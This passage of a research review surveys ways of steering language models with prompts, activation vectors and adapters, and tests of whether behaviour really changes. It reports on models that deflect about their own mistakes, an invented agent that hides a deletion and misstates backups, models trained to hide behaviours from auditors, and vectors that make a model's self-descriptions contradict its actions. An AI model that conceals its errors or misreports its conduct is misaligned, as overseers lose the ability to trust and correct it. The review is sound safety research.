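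Bigelow and colleagues used prompts containing between 0 and 128 example questions, all answered in character. They tested 25 different example counts at each of 29 steering strengths, and averaged the model's answers over 100 random sets of examples for each combination. They then fitted the four constants without the data from a few neighbouring strengths, and used the fit to predict the results at those strengths.

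On this held-out data, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, averaged across the five personas, was 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B needed far fewer examples than the small models. Predictions of the halfway point were nearly as good, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 in the three smaller models. For traits that the model was more likely to show from the start, including an interest in science and a desire to make allies, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.87.

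These correlations are impressive for an equation with four constants, but the test was fairly easy. Many combinations lie on the flat parts of the curve, where the answer is almost always the same, and most of the held-out strengths lay between strengths used to fit the equation. The equation also describes averages, so it is less informative about any single conversation.

The pattern holds only for moderate steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, this meant strengths between −3 and 3 for the three "dark" personalities and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. With much stronger steering, the answers moved towards 50/50, even after many examples. In another small model, Phi-4-mini, the vectors had no clear effect. The experiments measured yes-or-no statements about the model itself, so they don't show that choices with something at stake follow the same curve.

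### Which works better

The equation predicts how prompts and vectors combine, but not which produces better text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares them in a large test. It uses 500 concepts for each model layer studied, taken from a list of features that sparse autoencoders had found in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The task was to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each reply three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

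Prompting had the highest average score, at 0.894. Two light fine-tuning methods scored 0.741 and 0.615. ReFT-r1, a vector that Wu and colleagues trained for both detection and steering, scored 0.543, while the difference of means scored 0.239 and sparse autoencoder features 0.165. Prompting improved most with the larger model, rising from about 0.7 to 1.07. The difference of means was the best method for detecting concepts, so it is another example of a method that detects well but steers poorly.

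The training data may partly explain the low score for the difference of means. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contained a concept, while the Gemma model wrote those that did not, in reply to different instructions. The average difference therefore included differences between the two models' writing styles. The prompts also asked for the concepts by name, which is easy because most of them are topics or features of text. AxBench is good evidence that explicit prompts beat simple vectors at inserting a topic, but weaker evidence about dispositions or about prompts that only suggest them.

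In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later achieved a much higher score with sparse autoencoders by selecting and labelling the features more carefully. Their score came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, the weaker of the two fine-tuning methods above, but LoRA had scored well below prompting.

### Learning the strength from a prompt

*Steer Like the LLM* gets better results by treating a prompt as a form of activation steering and copying its effect. The method first prompts a model to write a response with a given trait. It then runs the model over that response twice, with and without the prompt, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The difference at each token is the prompt's effect on that token.

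For sycophancy, this effect was large on some tokens and almost absent on others. Fixed addition pushes every token equally, so it is a poor copy. The paper's alternative, Prompt Steering Replacement, calculates a separate strength from each token's activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(w^\top h + c,\ 0)\,z$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is the overall strength, and $w$ and $c$ are learned. If $w^\top h + c$ is negative, the token is not steered. Training uses only responses in which the prompt worked, and adjusts $z$, $w$ and $c$ to bring the steered activations as close as possible to those the prompt produced. The prompt is absent during steering, so this is still implicit steering.

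The paper compared methods on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, three traits from the persona vectors work. To make the comparison fair, it adjusted each method's strength until its output was as coherent as the output from prompting. The scores below are averages out of 100.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
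| Trained vector with fixed strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vector with strength per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors with fixed strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors with strength per token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Using a separate strength for each token clearly helps when steering one layer but makes little difference when steering all layers. The paper suggests this is perhaps because later layers redistribute a constant push to the appropriate tokens. Even with a fixed strength, training the vector to imitate a prompt adds 14 to 29 points over the difference of means, and steering every layer instead of one adds another 35 to 41. The best version performs about as well as prompting in the two Llama models and much better in Qwen.

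It also beat prompting on the parts of AxBench that the paper used, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger one. In the smaller model, the replies contained more of the concept but were noticeably less relevant to the instruction. Even a single fixed vector at one layer of the larger model scored 0.903 when trained this way, compared with 0.322 for the difference of means. The original result therefore reflects how researchers made the vectors as much as it reflects steering itself.

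Precise instructions are harder to replace with steering. On a test of formatting rules, such as writing a reply in a set number of sections, Gemma-2-9B got 86% right with prompting and 72% with the best steering method. Some of these rules contain a number, which a vector for "sections" can't specify. Vectors may be better suited to dispositions such as honesty because these don't need an exact value.

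### Comparisons on personality

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts, vectors and fine-tuning for steering emotions and the Big Five traits in four models. Prompts that included examples were the most effective overall. In Llama-3.1-8B, they produced the intended emotion in 87% of open-ended answers, with fluency of 4.6 out of 5. A vector added at two middle layers produced it in 75%, with fluency of 4.3. Stronger steering at every layer raised this to 92%, but fluency fell to 2.4.

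Prompts were harder to adjust than steering vectors. Adding words such as "slightly" or "intensely" changed the tone but had little influence on how often the emotion appeared. For extraversion, prompts with examples pushed nearly every answer on one test to 5 out of 5. A vector's effect grew steadily with its strength, and a vector confined to a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on that test.

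In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about vectors, although Blas and Ferrara also worked on the earlier study. They argue that earlier searches stopped too soon, because the best strength can be thousands of units in one layer and far less in another. They therefore measured strength relative to the distance between the average activations for a trait and its opposite, and kept raising it until the text lost fluency.

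With these settings, vectors beat a standard personality prompt in 11 of 14 models. The overall score adds the effects of steering each trait up and down, so 6 means no effect and 10 is the maximum. Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.1 with vectors and 8.7 with the prompt. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, the vectors failed almost completely. Their advantage in other models may be partly due to tuning. Blas and colleagues seem to have searched for the best layer and strength on the same scenarios they used in the final comparison, and the prompt had no comparable search. The answers were also at most 64 tokens long, which is too short to show some of the damage that steering does to text.

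In *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*, Handa, Wu and colleagues compared in-context examples, light fine-tuning and steering vectors in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They used balanced sets of responses high and low in each Big Five trait, and tested the steered models on general knowledge, agent tasks and demographic bias. Fine-tuning changed personality the most but made the models worse at their tasks. In-context examples also worked well, with little loss of ability, while vectors were competitive and could be switched on as the model ran. Agreeableness, the Big Five trait closest to cooperation and generosity, was the hardest to change with in-context examples.

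A good prompt usually steers a model better than a simple steering vector does. Vectors can match or outperform prompts when researchers train them or search widely for the best settings, but this takes much more work than writing a prompt.

### Fine-tuned trait adapters

A third option is to train a trait adapter, most commonly a LoRA, which is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. An adapter needs no text in the prompt and no change to the activations as the model runs, and it can be removed afterwards. Developers can also multiply its weights to strengthen or weaken the trait, or add several adapters together, although the traits don't stay fully separate. *FATE-5* (2026) describes an earlier system in which a second network generates an adapter for whatever personality the user requests. Frising and Balcells judge fine-tuning more reliable than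 vectors for broad changes in behaviour, but point out that each trait needs its own validated training set. In experiments on emotions, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that training a model to imitate emotional examples kept the text fluent and strengthened the emotion fairly smoothly as training went on, while training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was erratic. For extraversion, both training methods did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire and less well on open-ended answers.

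### Practical grounds for choosing

Access to the model often determines the choice, since users of most commercial models can change only the text. All three methods are possible with an open model, but steering with a vector requires software that can alter activations during generation, and the vector has to be extracted again for each new model.

Vectors work better than prompts when the amount of a trait matters, as it might for an agent that should make some concessions but not all. Blas and colleagues raised the strength in equal steps and found that the trait score followed a mostly straight line in 89% of cases. The probability of a single choice may not. In the invented example, where the log-odds start at −4, vectors worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 would produce probabilities of 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88%, so anyone setting the strength for a choice should measure the choice itself.

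Examples take up context, and each one adds less than the last. In the same example, it takes 16 to reach 50%, 20 more to reach 88% and another 28 to reach 98%. A vector takes up no context and is applied to every new token, which should help in long conversations where a persona in the prompt fades. But a prompt can still override it. Bigelow and colleagues also steered models away from the personas, and with enough examples in the prompt, the models still answered in character almost every time. Similarly, a long stretch of text in another character could outweigh a vector for generosity.

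Developers can read a prompt to check exactly what they asked for, but users may get the model to reveal it or may override it with their own instructions. A steering vector adds no text to the conversation, which makes its effect harder for users to remove by asking. It also makes it harder for them to know that someone has adjusted the model's character. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recommend telling users when such steering is active, limiting its intensity and keeping a record of the settings.

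Prompts usually do less damage to the text, so it makes sense to try them first. If a prompt isn't enough, adding a steering vector is often better than replacing the prompt with one. Blas and colleagues found that the combination beat either method alone in 13 of 14 models. On the formatting test in *Steer Like the LLM*, adding single-layer steering to the prompt raised accuracy from 86 to 93% in Gemma-2-9B with no real loss of coherence. In Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 62 to 86%, but coherence fell from 82 to 76.

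Combining them also lets a developer use less of each. In the invented example, a developer could reach 88% with 36 examples, with a vector worth 6, or with 16 examples and a vector worth 2. If the vector worth 6 would garble the text and 36 examples would leave too little room for the task, the mixture avoids both problems. Developers should still test it on conversations as long as those in actual use, since a few more examples on either side can have a large effect near the halfway point.

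## Checking whether behaviour changed or only self-description

Most trait scores reported so far come from questionnaires or judge models that rate a model's text. A steered model can score higher on both and still make the same choices as before. Someone who steers an investment agent towards caution wants it to take fewer risks with the money, not just describe itself as careful.

### Three kinds of measurement

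A questionnaire is the easiest test to run. The model rates statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" from 1 to 5, and the experimenter averages the ratings for each trait. These ratings are self-reports, so they can't show whether the model acts as it describes itself. They can also shift for reasons unrelated to the trait. Kocielnik and colleagues made several vectors from instructions that didn't mention personality and only told the model to choose large amounts instead of small ones. These vectors changed a Big Five score about as much as some of the vectors made from descriptions of risk-takers.

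Judge-model ratings are closer to ordinary use because the judge scores whole answers to open questions. But it can only score how an answer reads. Advice can sound frank while leaving out the most important fact, and a judge that sees only the answer may miss the omission.

In a behavioural task, the model has to make a decision, such as how much money to give away. This is the most direct evidence, but each task covers one narrow situation and the stakes are imaginary. The wording of the task can also affect the result. A model that turns over more cards in a gambling game may have become bolder or may only have come to prefer larger numbers. Sun and Zhang also found that a steered model's words and choices can diverge in economic games.

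### Self-reports and behaviour in 12 models

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaires with behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. One questionnaire measured the Big Five and the other measured self-regulation, meaning self-control and the pursuit of goals. The tasks came from psychology:

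- **Risk-taking:** In the Columbia Card Task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Most cards earn points, but some carry a large penalty.
- **Social bias:** The model matches terms for two social groups, such as typically White and Black names, with good and bad words.
- **Honesty:** The model answers factual questions, half of them altered to include made-up entities, and states its confidence twice. The researchers compare its confidence with its accuracy, and the two confidence ratings with each other.
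- **Sycophancy:** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again along with a user's opposing opinion. The researchers record whether it changes its answer.

Han and colleagues ran each test under 27 combinations of system prompt, randomness setting and repetition. They then checked whether self-reported traits predicted behaviour in the same direction as in people. For instance, more extraverted people tend to take more risks. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched the human direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the only model clearly above chance, matching the human direction in 82% of all its links.

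This part of the study is weak because the variation came from changes to the system prompt and the randomness setting, which may hardly have altered the model's character. If the differences in questionnaire scores were mostly noise, they couldn't have predicted much.

A second experiment avoided this by changing the trait on purpose. The researchers used explicit persona prompts, built from trait keywords in three styles, to make the models more agreeable or more self-regulated. They fitted a logistic regression to test how well a score predicted whether the persona prompt was present. The coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy, which in people tends to rise with agreeableness.

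These numbers are changes in log-odds, not points on a personality scale. When self-reported agreeableness was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the model had been given the persona were about 52 times as high, since $e^{3.95} \approx 52$. For sycophancy, the odds were only 1.03 times as high, so it doesn't help distinguish the two conditions. The comparison is slightly uneven because the self-report regression used all six traits at once, while the behavioural one used a single score.

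The sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three prompt styles and was significant in at least one, so the effect on behaviour was weak and inconsistent. The self-regulation persona had no significant effect on risk-taking in any style.

### The random-direction control

Activation steering allows a stricter comparison, since an experimenter can add the same vector when a model fills in a questionnaire and when it performs a task. In 2026 Kocielnik and colleagues did this for risk-taking in four open models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the card task and a balloon task, in which each pump adds money but may burst the balloon and lose it all. The models had to choose the number of cards or pumps in advance.

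One of the two questionnaires was a Big Five inventory, scored for the profile typical of risk-takers, which is high openness and extraversion and low scores on the other three traits. In the other, DOSPERT, the model rated how likely it would be to do each of 30 risky activities, such as betting a day's income at the races.

Adding any vector disturbs a model, even if the vector means nothing. A random-direction control measures how much of a change comes from this disturbance alone. Kocielnik and colleagues generated eight random vectors for each model and added them at the same layers and strengths as the real ones. They measured each vector's swing, which is the result with the vector added minus the result with it subtracted. They counted an effect only if the swing was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random swing.

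Suppose eight random vectors change the number of cards by −0.8, −0.5, −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Their average is 0 and their standard deviation is about 0.49, so a vector for boldness passes only if it changes the number by more than 3.5 standard deviations, or about 1.7 cards. The multiplier is this high because eight vectors give only a rough estimate of the spread. Testing whether the change differs from zero would be too lenient, since with enough repetitions even a change of a fraction of a card would pass.

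Measuring swings in these standard deviations also makes models easier to compare. In the card task, swings varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral, and random vectors moved Qwen further too. The adjustment worked poorly for DOSPERT, so its averages across models are less reliable.

The nine extraction methods fall into four groups by what the researchers built the vectors from. The table gives each group's median swing in standard deviations of the random swings.

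| Source of the vector | Example of the risk-seeking side | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (2 methods) | "Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| The model's own choices (2) | Rounds in which it favoured many cards | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker (3) | Someone who "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles (2) | Someone "outgoing, energetic, sociable" | 0.4 | 8.9 |

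Vectors built from descriptions of a person, either a risk-taker or a Big Five profile, beat the control in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and task. Vectors built from the model's own choices beat the control in all 16 behavioural combinations but had little effect on self-report.

Even at eight times the main steering strength, the average effect of the trait descriptions on behaviour stayed within the control's range. At twice the main strength and above, two of the risk-seeking vectors made Qwen more cautious in the card task.

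Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models the same texts as system prompts. At the main steering strength, a prompt typically had 11 times the effect of its vector. Trait descriptions still changed self-reports more than behaviour, so the gap is not specific to activation steering. Behaviour made up a median of 15% of the combined shift in behaviour and self-report for trait descriptions, compared with 51% for task instructions.

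The vectors built from choices do not avoid the problem, because they worked almost only on the task they came from. On the other task, they had 7% of the effect of vectors made for that task. A trait should carry over from the card game to the balloon game, so these vectors seem specific to one game. None of the nine methods seems to have isolated a general willingness to take risks.

### Removing wording cues

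Task instructions beat the control in 11 of 16 behavioural combinations and 24 of 32 self-report ones, which made them look like an exception. But "Flip as many cards as possible" is also an instruction to give a large number, so Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such shortcuts. One came from contrasting always turning over many cards with always turning over few. Another came from instructions to choose large or small numbers when answering questions such as how many copies to print. Others captured the format of a questionnaire or strong agreement with its statements.

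They then removed these directions from each steering vector $v$:

$$v' = v - \sum_i (v \cdot q_i)\, q_i$$

Here the $q_i$ are unit vectors, at right angles to each other, that span the shortcuts. For example, if $v$ is (3, 4) and the only shortcut is (1, 0), removing the part of $v$ along the shortcut leaves (0, 4).

After this removal, the task-instruction vectors kept an estimated 32% of their effect on behaviour and no longer beat the control at any strength. The vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74%. Each group of vectors that had an effect on self-report kept about two thirds of it.

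By itself, the "many cards" direction had about one and a half times as much effect on the card task as the vector built from the command to take maximum risks, though it was built from text with no mention of risk. Taking risks in this game means turning over many cards, so removing the cue may also remove some of the intended effect. But a vector that depends on the cue could fail, or even backfire, where the bolder choice is the smaller number, such as keeping less cash in reserve.

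### Making words and actions agree or conflict

The directions that moved self-report were nearly at right angles to those that moved behaviour. Removing whatever one set shared with the other left between 92 and 102% of the original effects. This makes it possible to combine a behaviour vector $B$ with a self-report vector $S$, both of length 1:

$$v = (1-\beta)\,B + s\,\beta\,S$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much of the mixture comes from the self-report vector, and $s$ is either +1 or −1. The researchers then rescaled the mixture to length 1. If $B$ is (1, 0), $S$ is (0, 1) and $\beta$ is 0.5, the rescaled mixture is (0.71, 0.71) when $s$ is +1 and (0.71, −0.71) when $s$ is −1. The second mixture pushes behaviour towards risk and self-report towards caution.

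With matching signs, behaviour and self-report moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With opposite signs, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases overall, and in 69 to 89% depending on the model. In these percentages, a slight movement counts as much as a large one.

Anyone who can alter a model's activations could make it take more risks while describing itself as more careful, and its questionnaire answers would then contradict its behaviour. Agreement between behaviour and self-description is also weak evidence of a shared trait, because an experimenter can produce it by steering each one separately.

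Kocielnik and colleagues studied one trait in small models. They read each decision from the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers instead of letting it write a reply. In the balloon task, the models put only about 4% of their probability on those answers because they rarely reply with a bare number. The balloon results therefore reflect only a small part of what the models might have written.

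### Multiple choice and open text

Frising and Balcells tested their Big Five directions by giving Llama 3.3 70B ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asking it to pick the five that fitted it best. As they increased the steering strength, the model switched in uneven steps from introverted statements, such as "I don't talk a lot", to extraverted ones. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength.

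The directions had little influence on open-ended writing, such as a reply to an unhappy customer. However, Frising and Balcells judged this by reading the answers without a scoring scheme, so they could have missed a subtle effect. They also suggest that a situation such as customer service may override the steering, as the character description did.

The forced choice measures self-report rather than behaviour, because the model is picking statements about itself. Half of the statements also came from the questionnaire used to build the steering vectors. The result shows that steering could change which self-descriptions the model endorsed, but not that it changed the model's personality.

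### The effect of question order

Even without steering, a questionnaire score depends on how the experimenter gives the test. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues used their PERSIST framework to give open models a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on three "dark" traits, with the questions in 250 different orders. The models answered one question at a time, with their earlier answers still in the conversation. Even with random sampling switched off, the standard deviation of answers to a single question was more than 0.3 points on a five-point scale in models with over 400 billion parameters, and it was higher in smaller models.

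Rewriting the questions to suit language models did not make the answers more consistent, and letting models reason before answering mostly made them less consistent. Keeping earlier answers in the conversation made models below 50 billion parameters less consistent and larger ones more consistent.

The 0.3 figure applies to single questions, and a trait score averages about nine of them. If the variations were independent, the average would vary by only about 0.1 points ($0.3/\sqrt{9}$), but they may well not be, since one early answer can influence all the later ones. Question order could then produce an apparent steering effect of 0.2 points, unless the steered and unsteered models received the questions in the same set of orders. Tosato and colleagues found that order matters only when the earlier questions remain in the context, so asking each question in a new conversation removes the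 problem.

### When the judge helped build the vector

In the persona vectors pipeline, a judge model selects the responses used to compute the vector. If the same judge then scores the steered text, the test is partly circular. For example, if the judge scores flattery as warmth, flattering responses will end up in the "warm" set, the vector will make the model more flattering, and the judge will score the steered text as warmer.

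Using another judge helps only if it doesn't share the mistake. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found signs that judges and self-reports may share a mistake. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and 25 models answered each item 30 times. Three judge models also rated 2,500 answers to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of them.

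Human raters and judge models broadly agreed about how the tested models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The tested models' self-reports barely correlated with the human ratings (0.09). For one trait, responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who checked that part of the questionnaire against judge models alone would have concluded that it worked.

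The gap between 0.53 and 0.18 is barely significant, and with 25 models it could be partly chance. Contreras also did not steer the models. But he found a clearer bias in verbosity ratings, which correlated with word count at 0.87 for judges and 0.44 for people. So if a steering vector makes answers longer, a judge may report a change that human readers would notice much less.

### Are these fair tests?

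One objection is that human psychology sets the wrong standard. Even in people, broad traits only weakly predict specific acts, with correlations rarely above about 0.20. A model might also have stable dispositions organised differently from ours. If so, we would learn little about them from its failure to match the human pattern.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, responded with a questionnaire about specific intentions, such as whether the model means to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. They tested 11 models on the same four kinds of behaviour as *The Personality Illusion*. When the questionnaire and the task were in one conversation, intentions and related attitudes predicted risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, while the Big Five predicted almost nothing. The correlation for intentions and attitudes averaged 0.40, about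 as strong as the link between intentions and behaviour in people.

Much of this correlation depended on the questionnaire and the task sharing a conversation. When the task took place in a separate one, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy and from 0.22 to 0.12 for risk-taking. It fell proportionally less for honesty, from 0.67 to 0.53. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Persona prompts made self-reports more stable but did not restore the correlation in any of the other nine. A better questionnaire helps, but much of its success seems to come from models following what is already in their context.

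The gap between self-description and behaviour remains even when the questions and the decisions are about the same thing. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into scenarios that required a decision. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most chose the impulsive option more than half the time. The middle of a rating scale isn't strictly comparable to choosing an option half the time, but the self-reports also often failed to predict which models were more impulsive than others.

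Matching the patterns found in people matters less for steering a model than for describing its personality. A developer who wants a cautious agent needs it to make cautious decisions, whether or not caution and conscientiousness go together in people.

The other objection, that the tasks may be poor measures, is harder to dismiss. In people, tests of risk-taking correlate only weakly with one another and with questionnaires. The sycophancy task uses dilemmas with no correct answer, so a model that changes its answer could be open-minded rather than sycophantic, and an agreeable character could politely keep its original answer. Calibrated confidence, the measure of honesty, may reflect self-knowledge more than willingness to tell the truth.

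Vectors built from the models' own choices strongly changed the results of the card and balloon tasks, so these tasks can detect a change in behaviour. But a single-number answer gives a trait no chance to act through reasoning. The altruism vector from Zhang and colleagues did change how much money a model gave away, although they built it from prompts for the same game. The risk-taking results are good evidence that trait descriptions often fail to change quick numerical choices in small models, and weaker evidence about longer tasks or other traits.

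### A test protocol

The following protocol guards against the problems above. The example is a vector meant to make a purchasing agent more cautious.

1. **Choose the behaviour before steering.** Write down which decisions should change and in which direction. Use at least two tasks that look different, and make the cautious choice the larger number in one and the smaller number in the other. A vector that only favours small numbers will then fail one of them.
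2. **Measure the unsteered model.** Give it the same tasks, question orders and sampling settings as the steered one. If it already makes the cautious choice 95% of the time, pick a harder task.
3. **Add a random-direction control.** Use at least eight random vectors of the same length, at the same layers, tokens and strength. Eight require a multiplier of 3.5, while 20 would bring it down to about 2.9. If the steering works through context, use neutral text of the same length instead.
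4. **Keep the behavioural task separate from any questionnaire.** Run them in different conversations, so that the model can't match its decisions to its earlier answers. Report the two results separately.
5. **Look for shortcuts.** Reword the task and swap the answer labels. If the vector came from instructions, build another one from the suspicious cue alone, such as "always buy fewer items", and see how much of the effect it reproduces.
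6. **Check coherence and capability.** Repeat the tests used to choose the steering strength, and count how often the model gives a valid answer at all. An agent that buys nothing because it can no longer complete an order has not become cautious.
7. **Test over several turns.** Repeat the decision after, say, one, ten and fifty turns of ordinary work. Include a user who argues for the risky option, since a trait may survive routine requests and still give way under pressure.
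8. **Use an unrelated judge.** Where text needs scoring, choose a judge model from a different developer than the one that filtered the responses for the vector. Have people rate a sample too, without telling them which answers came from the steered model, and compare answers of similar length.

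## Steering towards honesty

People who want a more honest model may want any of three things:

- **Accuracy:** what the model says is true.
- **Sincerity:** the model says what it believes, whether or not the belief is true.
- **Disclosure:** the model reveals what it has done, even if nobody asks the right question.

Suppose an agent that runs a shop's website accidentally deletes last month's orders. It believes the system backs up every night, but the backups stopped in March. When the owner asks whether the records are safe, the agent replies, "Yes, there's a backup from last night." The reply is sincere but inaccurate, and it leaves out the deletion. A vector for sincerity would leave the reply unchanged, because the agent already believes it. A vector for disclosure might get the agent to admit the deletion, but the agent would still say there was a backup from last night. A vector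 for accuracy can't supply a fact the agent never learned, and might only make it add something true but irrelevant, such as the number of orders this month.

The difference between sincerity and disclosure also limits lie detectors. Anthropic points out that these detectors score only what a model asserts, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

Sincerity is the hardest of these to test because the researcher has to establish what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving count a model as lying when it asserts something it believes to be false. They found that many models trained to lie did not meet this standard, because nobody had shown that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

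### Early work

Two projects from 2023 made honesty a common target for steering. Inference-time intervention aimed to make a model's answers more accurate. It used probes to find the parts of the model whose activations separated true answers from false ones, then shifted only those activations as the model wrote. Zou and colleagues, in their work on representation engineering, looked for a direction in the model's activations that separated honest from dishonest behaviour, and used it to steer and monitor the model.

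Astral Codex Ten's *The Road To Honest AI* describes one of Zou and colleagues' examples, in which a model truthfully gave its grade as a D−, but its honesty reading dipped as it did so. The model had given the letter D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%, so Zou and colleagues took the dip as a sign that it had considered lying. Results like this encouraged hopes that one direction could be used both to detect lies and to control how honest a model is.

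Some later results supported that hope. Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, made Llama-2-13b-chat more or less honest by adding or subtracting honesty vectors, and got a similar effect by fine-tuning the vectors into the model. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reported that most leading models did well on tests of truthfulness but often lied under pressure, and that representation engineering could make them more honest.

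### Getting a model to own up

Herbster and colleagues ran the most detailed steering experiments on honesty, mainly testing whether a model discloses its mistakes. In each scenario, the system prompt gives the model a job and describes a mistake it made in an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The person affected then asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions of the prompt differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

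The researchers recorded the model's own replies to both versions of 50 scenarios and trained a logistic regression classifier on the activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, the resulting direction was almost the same as the difference of means (cosine similarity 0.94, where 1 means identical). In Qwen3.6-27B, where honest and dishonest activations overlapped more, the similarity was 0.80.

They tested the vector by steering the model on 112 other scenarios under the dishonest prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored the replies for honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. It had a list of the facts the model should disclose, so leaving one out counted as dishonesty.

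The table gives the scores from steering every token, along with the change in Llama's accuracy on MMLU. Two methods, target steering and mirroring, change a token only if its projection falls below a threshold.

| Condition | Llama honesty | Llama coherence | Llama MMLU change | Qwen honesty | Qwen coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 94 | 95 |
| Dishonest prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 31 | 94 |
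| Fixed addition | 75 | 89 | −13 | 80 | 93 |
| Target | 77 | 87 | −16 | 66 | 92 |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | −3 | 54 | 93 |

Steering clearly made both models more honest, though neither was as honest as a model given an honest prompt. On the judge's scale, scores from 60 to 75 mean partial disclosure and scores from 45 to 59 mean evasion. Llama's average of 77 under target steering is at the bottom of the band for good disclosure with minor hedging.

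The averages may hide large differences between scenarios. If the margins of error in the paper are standard errors, Llama's scores under target steering had a standard deviation of about 29 points. That spread would mean the model confessed fully in some scenarios and kept deflecting in others.

In both models, mirroring damaged general ability the least but also recovered the least honesty. The other two methods seriously damaged Llama's general ability. A judge comparing steered and unsteered answers to ordinary requests preferred the steered ones only about 9% of the time with these methods, compared with 42% with mirroring. A model unharmed by steering would score 50%. In Qwen, target steering lowered the MMLU score by less than a point.

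A judge model can give high scores for the wrong reasons, so Herbster and colleagues also measured how similar the steered replies were to replies written under the honest prompt. In Llama, similarity peaked around layers 23 to 26, and the judge's scores peaked at layer 26. This agreement supports their choice of layer, but it can't show that the replies disclosed the right facts.

The researchers also ran 20 five-turn conversations, some about blunders such as posting a live access key in public code and others about real scandals such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating. In each turn, a simulated user asked about one concealed part of the failure, and pressed harder if the model minimised it. All three methods kept the model about as honest as it was under the honest prompt, perhaps because persistent questions made it harder for the model to leave things out.

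Fixed addition repeated the most text from earlier turns, while mirroring repeated about as much as the honest, unsteered model. Repeated four-word sequences within a single reply stayed below 5% for every method, so the damage was milder than in the longer conversations about compassion.

### Honesty, or ignoring an instruction?

The two sets of prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the vector may partly capture whether the model follows an order to deflect. Steering could then work by weakening the effect of that order without making the model more honest.

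This explanation has some support. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens Llama wrote and left the prompt's activations alone, honesty reached just 38 to 42. Much of the gain therefore depended on steering the prompt, which contains the order to deflect. Giving the model a harmless order, such as to answer in one sentence, would show whether the vector makes it disobey that too. A random-direction control would also help, but Herbster and colleagues do not report one.

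### Four tests beyond the original scenarios

Herbster and colleagues also applied the same vector to dishonesty from other sources. These are their results for Llama:

| Test | Source of the dishonesty | What the score measures | Unsteered | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Pressure in the prompt | Share of honest answers | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us | A game in which lying can help | Wins by the team being lied to | 49% | 95% | 80% |
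| AuditBench | Training to hide a behaviour | How often an investigator finds it | 42–44% | 83–91% (both methods) | 83–91% (both methods) |
| MASK after harmful fine-tuning | Pressure, plus training on risky financial advice | Share of honest answers | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

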